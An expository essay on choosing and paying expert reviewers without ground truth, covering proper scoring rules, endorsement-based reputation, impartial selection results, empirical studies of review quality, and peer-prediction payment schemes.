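# Selecting Expert Reviewers Without Ground Truth: Peer Endorsement, Demand Prediction and Peer Prediction

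## Reviewing work whose quality is never observed

In peer review, people who know a subject judge a piece of work in it, usually so that someone else can decide whether to publish, fund or buy it. That person must also decide whose reviews to trust. A record of which reviewers had been right would settle this, but no such record exists in most reviewing.

Suppose a journal editor with a pool of two hundred volunteer reviewers sends a manuscript to three of them. Two recommend publishing it and one recommends rejecting it. The editor publishes it, and two years later it has a few dozen citations and no reported errors. One would expect the same of a sound paper or an unsound one that nobody has checked, so the editor has learned almost nothing about which reviewers judged it correctly. After ten years of this, the editor has thousands of reviews and still no record of which were right.

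Editors tend to fall back on people they already know. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) describes, from an editor's perspective, sending more invitations for each usable report and relying repeatedly on a small group of dependable colleagues. That group is getting harder to rely on. *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals* (Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that invited reviewers at *Family Medicine* accepted 71% of the time in 2010, 42% in 2025 and 38% in the first four months of 2026. Editors who can't get enough reviews from people they know have to invite strangers, and they need some way to tell which of them are good reviewers.

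Comparing reviewers' decisions on the same work shows that the choice of reviewer matters, but not which reviewer to choose. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (Huang 2026, *The Review Lottery*). When the committees disagreed, one of them had made a mistake, but their decisions alone don't show which one.

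Nor does agreement prove that anyone was right. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, took the 2025 ratings from another machine learning conference, ICLR, and simulated the way reviewers move their scores toward each other during discussion, without adding any new information about the papers. The correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26. The share of selected papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. (A paper "belonged" if it ranked in the top 32% on whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common, which is the nearest thing to quality that ratings alone can supply.)

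Here, the organiser is whoever runs the reviewing, and quality is the property of the work that the organiser cares about but never observes directly. A journal might care about soundness, and a shop about usefulness to buyers. Ground truth is a trustworthy record of quality that somebody could check a review against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives several reasons why it may be missing. There may be no objective fact to record, or the fact may stay private, like how often a product breaks down in its owner's home. The fact may arrive too late to matter to the reviewer. It may also depend on the review itself. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a student can always make the outcome agree with a negative rating.

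A signal is what a reviewer privately learns by examining a work. Signals are usually noisy, so two careful reviewers can get different signals from the same manuscript. Signals about easily observed features, such as length or polish, take little effort to get, and reviewers can agree on them without judging quality.

### Honesty, effort and expertise

An organiser wants a reviewer to report honestly, put in effort and be good at reviewing. Designers of reviewing schemes often treat these as one goal, but a scheme can easily achieve one without the other two.

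Honesty means that the report matches the reviewer's signal. Miller and colleagues list the usual reasons it might not: reviewers like to be nice, fear retaliation, have conflicts of interest, or shade the report to look good themselves. Effort is the time and attention a reviewer spends on getting a signal. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that if careful reading takes any effort and the reward is the same either way, a self-interested reviewer will not do it.

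A payment scheme can remove the incentive to lie without encouraging effort. Under a flat fee, for example, reviewers can't earn more by lying, but a reviewer who reads nothing and reports nothing also counts as truthful, as Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) observe in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*.

Expertise is the ability to obtain signals that are informative about quality. An honest and hard-working reviewer can lack it, and will then faithfully report a misunderstanding. The little evidence on seniority as a substitute measure of expertise is discouraging. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the senior reviewers who oversaw the process at NeurIPS 2020 rated the reviews of less experienced colleagues slightly higher than those of more experienced ones. Those ratings are themselves opinions, so they do not settle who was more expert.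 *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as general, because there is no standard against which to measure the quality of a review.

### The quadratic score

The best-understood tool for getting honest reports is a payment for forecasts. Suppose the editor asks a reviewer how likely a paper is to collect at least twenty citations within two years. The reviewer states a probability p. Two years later the editor looks up the answer and writes x = 1 if the paper got there and x = 0 if it did not. The quadratic score is

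1 − (x − p)²

A forecast of 1 scores 1 if it comes true and 0 if it fails. If the reviewer believes the chance is 0.7, their expected score depends on which forecast they report.

| Stated forecast p | Score if the paper gets there | Score if it does not | Average the reviewer expects, believing 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
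| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Honest reporting gives the highest expected score for any belief, not just 0.7. If a reviewer's real belief is q and they report p, their expected score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)². Their report affects only the last term, which lowers the score unless p equals q.

A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest on average when the forecaster states their real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well, as is the case here. The squaring matters because plain absolute error lacks this property, and showing this is an exercise in the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). With a score of 1 − |x − p|, the same reviewer would expect 0.58 from an honest 0.7 and 0.70 from a forecast of 1, so exaggerating would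 raise their expected score.

Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves it proper. Miller and colleagues, whose own quadratic rule is this one doubled and lowered by 1, use that freedom to pay for effort. In an invented example, a reviewer starts at 0.5, and a careful reading would move that belief to either 0.7 or 0.3. Without reading, the best forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.75 for certain. Reading raises the expected score by 0.04, to 0.79, so if the reviewer values the time it takes at $20, the organiser must offer more than $500 per point. Even at $500 per point, a reviewer who never opens the manuscript would earn $375. The organiser could avoid this by subtracting $375 from everyone's payment, but a reviewer who reads carefully would then either receive $80 or owe $120, and few volunteers would accept those terms. The arithmetic also assumes that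 reviewers care only about the average payment. A reviewer who dislikes risk has a reason to report a forecast closer to 0.5 than their actual belief.

A larger problem is that the score rewards honesty about x, which in this example is a citation count. The editor would much rather ask about quality, but quality is never observed, so there would be no value of x to use in the score.

### Paying a reviewer and selecting one

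Gneiting and Raftery distinguish between using a scoring rule to encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest and using one to rank forecasters once the outcomes are known. For an editor, the first use corresponds to paying for a review and the second to selecting a reviewer, and the two have different requirements.

A payment rule has to reward honest answers only on average, so it can motivate reviewers from the first manuscript. The reviewer in the table has a reason to answer 0.7 before anyone knows how the paper fares. Selection, however, relies on the scores reviewers actually received, which depend on luck. If that reviewer's beliefs are accurate, a colleague who reads nothing and always answers 0.5 will still score better on three papers in ten.

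Reviewers also do not get the same papers. A reviewer who correctly gives every manuscript a 0.9 chance of success will average a score of 0.91, while an equally accurate reviewer whose manuscripts all have a 0.7 chance will average 0.79. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. Weather forecasters handle this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a routine reference forecast. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, so a correction that makes the ranking fairer can give people a reason to misreport. For the quadratic version, the advantage of misreporting shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows.

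An editor could try to separate evaluating reviewers from giving them incentives by paying them nothing and privately ranking them on reviews they have already written. This works until the reviewers learn of the ranking. Once invitations or prestige depend on it, the ranking acts as a reward, and the same incentive issues apply.

### What can stand in for quality

Because the editor cannot compare a review with the quality of the work, the organiser has to score a reviewer's report or forecast against some other quantity. We call this quantity the reference outcome.

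An endorsement is a reviewer's recorded judgement that another reviewer's review is good. The organiser computes a reviewer's endorsement reputation from the endorsements their reviews receive. In demand prediction, reviewers forecast later demand for the work, and their forecasts are scored when the figures come in. Later demand means a measured response to the work after review, such as citations, downloads, sales or reuse. In peer prediction, reviewers are paid for a report according to its statistical relation to other reviewers' reports. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, people give an answer and forecast other people's answers, and answers that turn out more common than forecast are rewarded.

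In demand prediction, the reference outcome comes from outside the group of reviewers. Lehmann prefers this kind of arrangement wherever it is available, because a reviewer scored against a real outcome with a proper scoring rule does best by being honest, whatever the others do. In the other schemes, each reviewer's reward depends on what other reviewers write, so the best report depends on what the reviewer expects them to write. The designer can then usually ensure only that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each reviewer's best choice if the others are also honest.

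An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium where everybody else does it, and so is driving on the right. If two reviewers each receive $10 whenever their verdicts match, both can collect every time by writing "accept" on every manuscript without opening it. If only one of them started reading and reporting honestly, that reviewer would do extra work and lose the $10 whenever the honest verdict was "reject". An equilibrium in which all reviewers ignore the work and report by a fixed rule is called uninformative. In a truthful equilibrium, no reviewer gains by misreporting while the others report honestly. A scheme may have both kinds, so an editor who knows that it has a truthful equilibrium still can't tell which one the reviewers will settle into.

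Many schemes have truthful equilibria in theory. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them, judged that there was only sparse and weak evidence that they make real people more truthful, and could not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Lehmann mainly blames their complexity, since an incentive is unlikely to work on respondents who do not understand it.

### An essay with three features

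Kong and Schoenebeck supply an example small enough to calculate with and rich enough to show where the schemes part ways. Ten reviewers judge one essay. The essay is good or bad in quality, well or badly written, and long or short. Quality and writing usually go together, with these probabilities:

| | Good writing | Bad writing |
|---|---|---|
| Good quality | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bad quality | 0.1 | 0.4 |

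Length is unrelated to either, and the essay is equally likely to be long or short. A reviewer can examine each feature and receive a favourable or an unfavourable signal. For length, "favourable" means that the essay looked long. The next table gives the chance of a favourable signal.

| Feature examined | If the essay is good on it (or long) | If the essay is bad on it (or short) |
|---|---|---|
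| Quality | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Writing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length | 1 | 0 |

Given the essay, each reviewer's signals are independent of everyone else's, and a reviewer's signal on one feature is independent of their signals on the other two. Quality is the feature the organiser cares about and the one reviewers see least clearly. It also costs the most to examine. Two of the ten reviewers can do it cheaply and eight cannot, with effort in arbitrary units:

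| | Length | Writing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low-cost reviewers | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Eight high-cost reviewers | 1 | 4 | 10 |

A reviewer who puts in enough effort to judge quality also gets the writing and length signals. One who stops at the writing also gets the length signal, but learns only what the writing suggests about quality.

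## Reputation from peers who endorse a review

Reviewers of the same paper can often read each other's reports, so an editor can collect endorsements from them without waiting to see what happens to the paper.

The simplest endorsement reputation is a count of the endorsements a reviewer has received. An alternative is the average number of endorsements per review. A reviewer with 30 endorsements for 100 reviews beats one with 18 endorsements for 20 reviews on the count, but loses on the average. The count favours people who review a lot, which the average corrects, but an average can be perfect after a single lucky review. To calculate the average fairly, the organiser also has to know how often colleagues read a review and chose not to endorse it, which many systems never record. Ban and Linial (2010), in *The Dynamics of Reputation Systems*, point out that web links and academic citations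 have no negative form, and that sales figures leave out everyone who decided not to buy.

Endorsement counts also favor whoever is already ahead. In Ban and Linial's model, users take each question to the expert with the higher reputation, and go to the second expert only if the first one fails them. Each satisfied user adds one point to an expert's reputation. Suppose the leader satisfies 55% of users and the rival would satisfy 84%. Out of 100 users, the leader earns 55 points. The other 45 users go to the rival, who earns about 38. The worse expert's lead grows, and letting old points expire would not help, because the leader earns new ones faster. With enough users, a leader who satisfies at least half of them will almost certainly stay ahead of any rival, even a perfect one. An editor who always starts with the most endorsed reviewer creates the same problem. The problem shrinks if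 people go back to whoever last served them well. In that version of the model, the 84% expert eventually takes the lead.

### Weighting endorsements by the endorser's reputation

A plain count gives an endorsement from a careless reviewer the same weight as one from an excellent reviewer. The organiser can instead give more weight to endorsements from people with high reputations. Each person's reputation then depends on everyone else's, so the organiser calculates them all together by solving a set of simultaneous equations.

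Let each reviewer divide one unit of endorsement among the colleagues they endorse, and let w(j, i) be the share that reviewer j gives to reviewer i. Reviewer i's reputation is then

r(i) = the sum over all j of r(j) × w(j, i)

with all the reputations adding up to 1. If everyone handed out their reputation in proportion to their endorsements, everyone would get back exactly what they gave away. Mathematicians call a list of numbers with this property an eigenvector. Google's PageRank uses a version of the idea to rank web pages, with links as the endorsements, and EigenTrust uses one to rate the members of file-sharing networks.

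Three reviewers are enough to see how it behaves.

| Who endorses whom | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits between B and C, who both endorse A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A splits between B and C, B endorses C, C endorses A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A splits between B and C, who endorse only each other | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, A's 0.50 splits into 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C, and they pass all of it back. In the bottom row, B and C pass their reputation back and forth and none of it reaches A, so A's endorsements are worth nothing either. This can happen even if the quality of A's reviews doesn't change.

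PageRank softens this by giving every page a small constant amount of importance. If the organiser shares out 15% of all reputation equally and distributes the rest according to endorsements, A ends up with 0.05 in the bottom row, and B and C with 0.475 each. An organiser who already trusts A could give A the whole 15%, but A would still have only 0.15, while B and C would have 0.425 each.

A more drastic option is to have no common score. The system can instead calculate separate scores for each user, starting with the people that user endorses, then the people they endorse, and so on. Strangers who endorse each other then have no influence on a user who trusts none of them. However, newcomers whom nobody has endorsed get no score. The system also leaks information, since anybody can open a blank account, endorse one person and see whom that person trusts.

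### What an endorser gains

Once reputation brings invitations or prizes, reviewers have a reason to consider how the endorsements they give affect their own reputation. Under the weighted system, B in the table does best by endorsing people who endorse B, regardless of the quality of their reviews. If only B switches, from endorsing A to endorsing C, B loses reputation, because half of whatever B gives to A comes back to B. If B and C switch together, both double their reputation.

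If the organiser simply counts endorsements, reviewers cannot change their own totals, but they can affect who makes the top few by changing other people's. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) mentions a race between celebrities to reach a million Twitter followers. The winner, Ashton Kutcher, could have improved his chances by following nobody.

A selection rule is impartial if a person's own endorsements can never affect whether that person is selected. Much of the literature calls this property strategyproofness. An easy way to achieve it is to invite everyone who has at least, say, five endorsements, since no reviewer can then gain by withholding endorsements from rivals. However, *PeerNomination* (Lev, Mattei and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that the organiser then no longer controls how many people get in.

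Impartiality is much harder to achieve when the number of places is fixed. Suppose an organiser must pick one of two reviewers who endorse each other, and the rule picks the first. If the second reviewer withdraws their endorsement, an impartial rule can't let that change whether the second reviewer wins. It must therefore still pick the first, who now has no endorsements, over the second, who has one.

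Alon and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of reviewers and any fixed number of places, unless everyone gets a place or the rule uses chance. There is always some pattern of endorsements for which the rule leaves out the only person anyone endorsed.

To see why, suppose an impartial rule never does this. When there are no endorsements, the rule still leaves somebody out; call that person Z. Now consider only the cases in which each of the other reviewers endorses either Z or nobody. With n reviewers, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such cases. Z gets a place in all of them except the one with no endorsements, so Z gets a place in an odd number of cases. Everyone else gets a place in an even number of cases, because the cases come in pairs that differ only in that person's own endorsement, and under an impartial rule the person gets a place in both or in neither. The total number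 of places filled across all the cases is therefore odd. But the rule fills k places in every case, so the total is k × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is even. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can exist.

The problem remains even if everyone must endorse somebody. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, studied a single prize for which each person must nominate exactly one other person. They proved that no impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that anyone nominated by everybody else wins. Secret ballots are more limiting still. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) summarizes the result that an impartial rule that ignores who cast which ballot must give the prize to the same person every time.

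The usual way around these results is to divide the reviewers into groups. In the simplest version of Alon and colleagues' method, the organiser splits them into two groups at random and fills about half the places from each group, counting only endorsements from the other group. Reviewers' endorsements then can't affect who wins the places they are competing for. However, the method ignores endorsements within each group, and may pass over good reviewers if too many of them land in the same one. On average, the people selected have at least a quarter as many endorsements as the most endorsed people. With more groups, this shortfall shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows.

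When only one reviewer is selected, the loss stays large. *Optimal impartial selection* describes a randomised rule whose winner has, on average, at least half the maximum number of nominations, and no impartial rule can guarantee more. This limit follows from the case of the two reviewers who endorse each other. One of them has at most a 50% chance of winning. If that reviewer withdraws their endorsement, an impartial rule must leave their chance unchanged, even though they are now the only person with any support.

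Holzman and Moulin's method uses no randomness. It divides people into districts, and anyone whom a majority of their district nominates becomes a local winner. Everyone else then chooses among the local winners. If there are none, the prize goes to a default person whom the organiser named in advance, even if nobody nominated them.

Dividing people into groups protects against individuals who act alone, but not against people like B and C who act together. Alon and colleagues show that a rule that resists every such coalition can do hardly any better than drawing names at random. Impartial rules are also hard to combine with weighted reputation. Lev and colleagues reject PageRank-style weights for their selection method because a reviewer who changed one ranking would alter most other reviewers' weights, including those of the people judging that reviewer.

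### Why impartial endorsers have no reason to read carefully

Under impartial endorsement, as under a flat fee, endorsers have no selfish reason to lie, but none to read the review either. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026) prove a version of this in *PeerBTS* for groups whose members evaluate each other to decide which of them to select. They show that a mechanism cannot give anyone a reason to put in effort if it is anonymous (no member has more influence than another), gives nobody a reason to misreport, and uses only the evaluations as input.

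The proof assumes that a member cares only about being selected and saving effort. Because the mechanism is truthful, the member's chance of selection does not depend on what they write about others. A careful evaluation takes work and does not improve that chance, so the member submits a random one.

An endorsement is an evaluation of a review, so the theorem applies to it directly. An impartial endorsement system can still give people a reason to write good reviews, because other people's endorsements decide their reputation. But it relies on those other people to read the reviews properly, and does not reward them for doing so. Some will do it anyway, out of conscience or interest in the subject, and Lyon and colleagues say they are not disparaging these reviewers.

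The theorem is well supported for mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the others do. Lyon and colleagues also state it for mechanisms that have only a truthful equilibrium, where honesty is best if the others are honest, but this claim is less secure because the proof assumes that one member's evaluation is unrelated to the others'. People who carefully read the same review tend to reach similar opinions, and peer prediction starts from the idea that a mechanism can use that relation to reward reading. Lyon and colleagues conclude that the organiser must ask for at least one more piece of information, and their scheme asks each reviewer to forecast the others' verdicts. Asking for more is one way to reward effort, but the proof does not show that it is the only way.

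Another approach is to give up impartiality. *PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) describes a pilot at the US National Science Foundation in which each applicant for funding ranked seven other applicants' proposals. Applicants received a bonus that grew as their marks came closer to the average of the other reviewers' marks. This gave them a reason to read the proposals, but it rewarded them for guessing the average opinion even if they disagreed with it.

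### A proposed platform with rated reviews

One proposal for an online research platform combines many of these ideas. Users rate papers from 1 to 10 and must explain their ratings. Other users then rate those reviews from −3 to 3 with a slider, without having to explain their ratings. Users gain karma, a running total, for good papers, reviews and comments. The more karma users have, the more their ratings count, and users with negative karma can comment but have no effect on a paper's score.

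In the proposal, a review's score is the average of its ratings, weighted by the square root of each rater's karma. Averaging is meant to stop a review from scoring well just because many people read the paper it discusses. The square root gives someone with four times as much karma only twice the influence, to keep a few people with high karma from dominating. A rating's weight also depends on the rater's stated confidence, which lets a good researcher admit to knowing little about a topic.

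Karma also halves every twelve months. In the proposal's example, an imaginary reviewer who writes two well-rated reviews a week earns about 3 karma a month. The reviewer has 16 karma after six months and 34 after eighteen, compared with 10 for the median user. At that rate, the total would level off at a little over 50, where losses would equal earnings. Because old karma fades, a newcomer can catch up with someone who was excellent a decade ago, though probably not with someone who has more readers and is still active.

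New users need an existing user to vouch for them, and the score of a newcomer's first paper also changes the karma of whoever vouched. This part of the design deals best with the problem of effort, because users can lose karma by vouching for a stranger without reading their work and gain it by finding a talented unknown.

People who rate reviews have no such stake. They gain nothing by rating carefully, and careless rating hurts them only if others notice a pattern. The design also isn't impartial. If a critic regularly gives your reviews low scores, you can rate the critic's reviews low, which reduces the critic's karma and so the weight of their next rating of you. The proposal includes software meant to catch this by looking for users who consistently rate one person far below everybody else.

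### Do endorsements track skill?

In the largest experiment on the question, at NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 7,740 people to judge reviews of submitted papers and collected 24,638 evaluations on a scale from 1 to 7. The evaluators included the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the senior reviewers in charge of them, and outsiders with relevant expertise.

The study included a randomised trial of review length. The researchers padded ten reviews without adding any content, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 outside evaluators then saw either the original or the padded version of one review. The originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. Evaluators were especially likely to say that the padded versions covered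 everything a review should. Senior reviewers gave the padded versions 0.39 points more than the originals, and ordinary reviewers gave them 0.58 more.

Longer reviews may well be better on average when nobody pads their reviews to look better, because people with more to say write more. Length will probably become a weaker sign of quality once it improves a reviewer's reputation, since padding is much easier than finding another flaw.

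Authors were poor judges of reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author judged two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar scores from people other than the authors. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. The other groups of evaluators showed no strong preference for favourable reviews, which is a good reason to collect endorsements from fellow reviewers instead. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) still proposes that authors rate reviews. To counter these biases, it suggests releasing each review to the authors in two stages and limiting the length of what they see first.

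Evaluators also disagreed with each other a good deal. When two evaluators had judged the same two reviews, and neither had given them equal scores, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time. Random scores would have produced 50%. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each score into the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency, and everything else. By their estimates, only about a third of the variation in fellow reviewers' scores comes from the review. That third includes anything evaluators respond to in the same way, so it could reflect a shared taste for long reviews as well as quality.

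Nothing depended on these evaluations, and the evaluators were volunteers. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, or might make them reward their friends, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

It also had no ground truth. An older experiment, which Goldberg and colleagues summarise, came closer to having one. Its researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws, sent it to reviewers, and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer found, though the relation was far from perfect. This is the most direct evidence that people can recognise a good review.

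### Reputation in general

People may also endorse a colleague because of who the colleague is, without looking closely at any particular review. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well this kind of reputation predicts performance. They held six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions. They then answered five to ten such questions, whose answers the researchers knew, discussed them, and answered again.

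The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, even though in some workshops most participants had never met. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between a person's status and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that people with higher status made smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

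That is weaker evidence against status than it appears. Each workshop had at most 25 people, so a correlation had to be about 0.4 or stronger to be significant. After the discussion, five of the six correlations were negative, and their average was about −0.2. These results are consistent with status being slightly informative or not informative at all. The experts also judged each other on short introductions about training and experience, with no piece of work to examine.

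DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had a larger sample and looked at formal academic standing. They paid online workers to press two keys in alternation for ten minutes, and varied the pay or encouragement they offered. They then asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people had worked under 15 of these conditions. Academics with higher rank or more citations were not more accurate, and full professors did, if anything, slightly worse than assistant professors. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better.

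A short test worked better than reputation. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one condition helped predict accuracy on the others, especially among people who were not academic experts. They used this and other measures, such as time spent on the survey, to pick out the most promising fifth of the students, whose individual forecasts were about 15% more accurate than the academics'. The task was artificial and the forecasts took only minutes, so experts may have more of an advantage on questions where long study helps. Forecasting an experiment's results is also a different skill from reviewing a paper.

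Evidence from actual reviewing supports this. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) covers 2,856 editor-rated reviews by 306 reviewers at a medical journal. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal mostly failed to predict the ratings, so the editors were evidently not just rewarding seniority. An organiser who wants useful endorsements should therefore attach each one to a particular review, preferably with the reviewer's name hidden, rather than ask people which colleagues they respect.

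### Judging the reasoning

The best argument for endorsement is that a person can judge the reasons in a review as well as its verdict. Suppose a reviewer recommends rejecting a paper because its method is unfashionable, and the paper later turns out to contain a serious error. A score based only on the verdict would give the reviewer full credit, but a colleague who read the review would know that the reviewer had missed the error.

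The advantage disappears if endorsers approve of reviews just because they agree with them. In the previous section's example, an essay's writing is easier to judge than its quality. Endorsers who look only at the writing and endorse any review whose verdict matches their own will endorse a review based on writing 82% of the time and one based on quality about 60% of the time. Endorsers who examine quality also agree slightly more often with reviews based on writing (about 60% of the time) than with those based on quality (58%). If endorsers compare only verdicts, the two reviewers who can judge quality with little effort would do better to base their reviews on the writing.

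Reading the reasons can reverse this, because a flaw is often much easier to check than to find. A reviewer might spend two days discovering that a proof divides by zero, and a colleague who couldn't have found the mistake could confirm it in five minutes once the review gives the line number. The experiment with deliberate flaws used this kind of problem, and editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that found more of the flaws.

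Other judgements are harder to check. A reviewer who writes that a result is correct but unimportant, or that an experiment will not generalise, may be unable to point to a specific line as evidence. A colleague then needs nearly as much expertise to evaluate the review as the reviewer needed to write it. Colleagues without that expertise have little to judge the review by except its length, how confident it sounds, and whether they already agreed with it.

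## Peer prediction: payment by comparison with another reviewer

An organiser who pays people to endorse reviews has to find out whether they read the reviews first. Miller and colleagues discuss this problem using the example of Slashdot, a news site where some users rate the ratings that other users gave to comments. They argue that rating the ratings only moves the problem of honesty and effort up one level, and that the time would be better spent rating the comments. In peer prediction, two people review the same work, and instead of using endorsers, the organiser pays each reviewer by a formula that compares their reports.

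The obvious formula, a bonus for agreeing with another reviewer, can reward false reports when one answer is more common than the other. Miller and colleagues give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed buyer will conclude that the product is probably bad, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the disappointed buyer is paid a bonus for agreeing with the next buyer, they do best by claiming to be pleased.

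### Turning a report into a forecast

Under the method that Miller and colleagues published in 2005, reviewers report only their own signals. The organiser uses each reported signal to forecast another reviewer's report, and pays the reviewer according to how accurate that forecast is.

Suppose Ann and Ben both review the essay described earlier, and examine only its quality. Before reading, Ann thinks it has a 0.5 chance of being good. A favourable signal raises this to 0.7. Ben will get a favourable signal with probability 0.7 if the essay is good and 0.3 if it is bad, so Ann should expect Ben's signal to be favourable with probability

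0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

After an unfavourable signal, the same calculation gives 0.42. The organiser can do both calculations in advance. If Ann reports "good", the organiser enters a forecast on her behalf that Ben has a 0.58 chance of reporting "good". If she reports "bad", the forecast is 0.42. The organiser then pays Ann the forecast's quadratic score against Ben's actual report.

| Ann's report | Forecast that Ben reports "good" | Score if Ben reports "good" | Score if Ben reports "bad" | Average Ann expects after a favourable signal |
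|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.58 | 0.8236 | 0.6636 | 0.7564 |
| "Bad" | 0.42 | 0.6636 | 0.8236 | 0.7308 |

Honesty earns 0.0256 more than lying. It also earns more in general, because if Ben is honest, the forecast attached to Ann's honest report is exactly what she believes about Ben's report, and a proper scoring rule pays her most, on average, when the forecast matches her belief. Ann doesn't need to follow the arithmetic, but she must trust the organiser to do it correctly.

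Favourable and unfavourable signals are equally common in this example, so Ann's score depends only on whether the two reports match, and the method amounts to a bonus for agreeing. In the product example, the method differs from such a bonus. Miller and colleagues score that example with the logarithmic rule, another proper rule, which gives a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The disappointed buyer expects −0.69 from honesty and −0.75 from lying, even though lying makes a match more likely.

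The incentive to read the essay is weak. If Ben is honest and Ann reports "good" without opening it, she expects a score of 0.7436, so reading adds only 0.0128 points. If she values her reading time at $20, the organiser must offer more than $1,560 per point, compared with $500 in the earlier citation example. The price is higher because Ben's report is a noisy substitute for the essay's quality. A "good" signal raises Ann's probability that the essay is good from 0.5 to 0.7, but raises her probability that Ben will report "good" only to 0.58.

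### When honesty stops paying

The proof assumes that Ann and the organiser start from the same beliefs, known as a common prior. Suppose Ann knows that these essays come from an unusually strong class and thinks 90% of them are good, while the organiser still assumes half are. After an unfavourable signal, Ann thinks there is a 0.62 chance that Ben will report "good". Honestly reporting "bad" would commit Ann to a forecast of 0.42, while falsely reporting "good" would commit Ann to 0.58, which is much closer to Ann's own estimate. Ann therefore expects to earn 0.72 by being honest and 0.76 by lying. Miller and colleagues suggest letting reviewers report such background beliefs too, preferably before they see the work, since reading it may influence those beliefs.

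The organiser must also know how likely each signal is for good and bad work. A journal can estimate this from a long history of ratings, which a new journal lacks. Small mistakes do no harm in the essay example, because the quadratic rule favours whichever available forecast is closer to the reviewer's belief, and this will usually still be the honest one. Larger mistakes are likely when reviewers have different tastes. On a panel of economists and computer scientists, the organiser would need separate probabilities for each group's opinion of each kind of proposal.

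Ann must also be able to learn something about Ben's signal from her own. If she can't, both reports lead to the same forecast and she has no reason to prefer the honest one. Miller and colleagues show that this happens only by coincidence, but if the signals are weakly related, her incentive to be honest is still weak. Another problem arises if Ann knows something else that helps her predict Ben's report. An economist who can guess how computer scientists will react to a proposal may do better by reporting that guess than by giving an honest opinion. Miller and colleagues compare this to employees who tell the boss what the boss already thinks. They propose asking for separate ratings from the point of view of each discipline.

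Finally, Ben has to be honest. If everyone always reports "good", each reviewer earns 0.8236, more than honest reviewers average, without having to read anything. A reviewer who switched to "bad" would get only 0.6636, so this is also an equilibrium, though an uninformative one.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each reviewer's partner at random after the reports are in, and sending work with suspicious ratings to an outside expert. The organiser can also take the money for each reviewer's score out of another reviewer's payment, so that the payments add to zero. Reviewers who all report "good" then earn nothing overall. But honest reviewers also average zero, and they have spent time reading, so the colluders are still better off.

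The order of the reports can also matter. If each reviewer's score depends on the next person's report, the last reviewer has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The second-to-last reviewer then can't rely on the last report being honest, and the problem spreads back to the first reviewer. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring those reviewers against each other in a ring.

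### Comparing reports on different works

An organiser who looks at one essay at a time can't tell whether Ann and Ben agree about the essay or simply call every essay good. Comparing their reports across several essays shows which. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, credits Dasgupta and Ghosh with introducing this approach for yes-or-no reports in 2013. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to longer scales in 2016.

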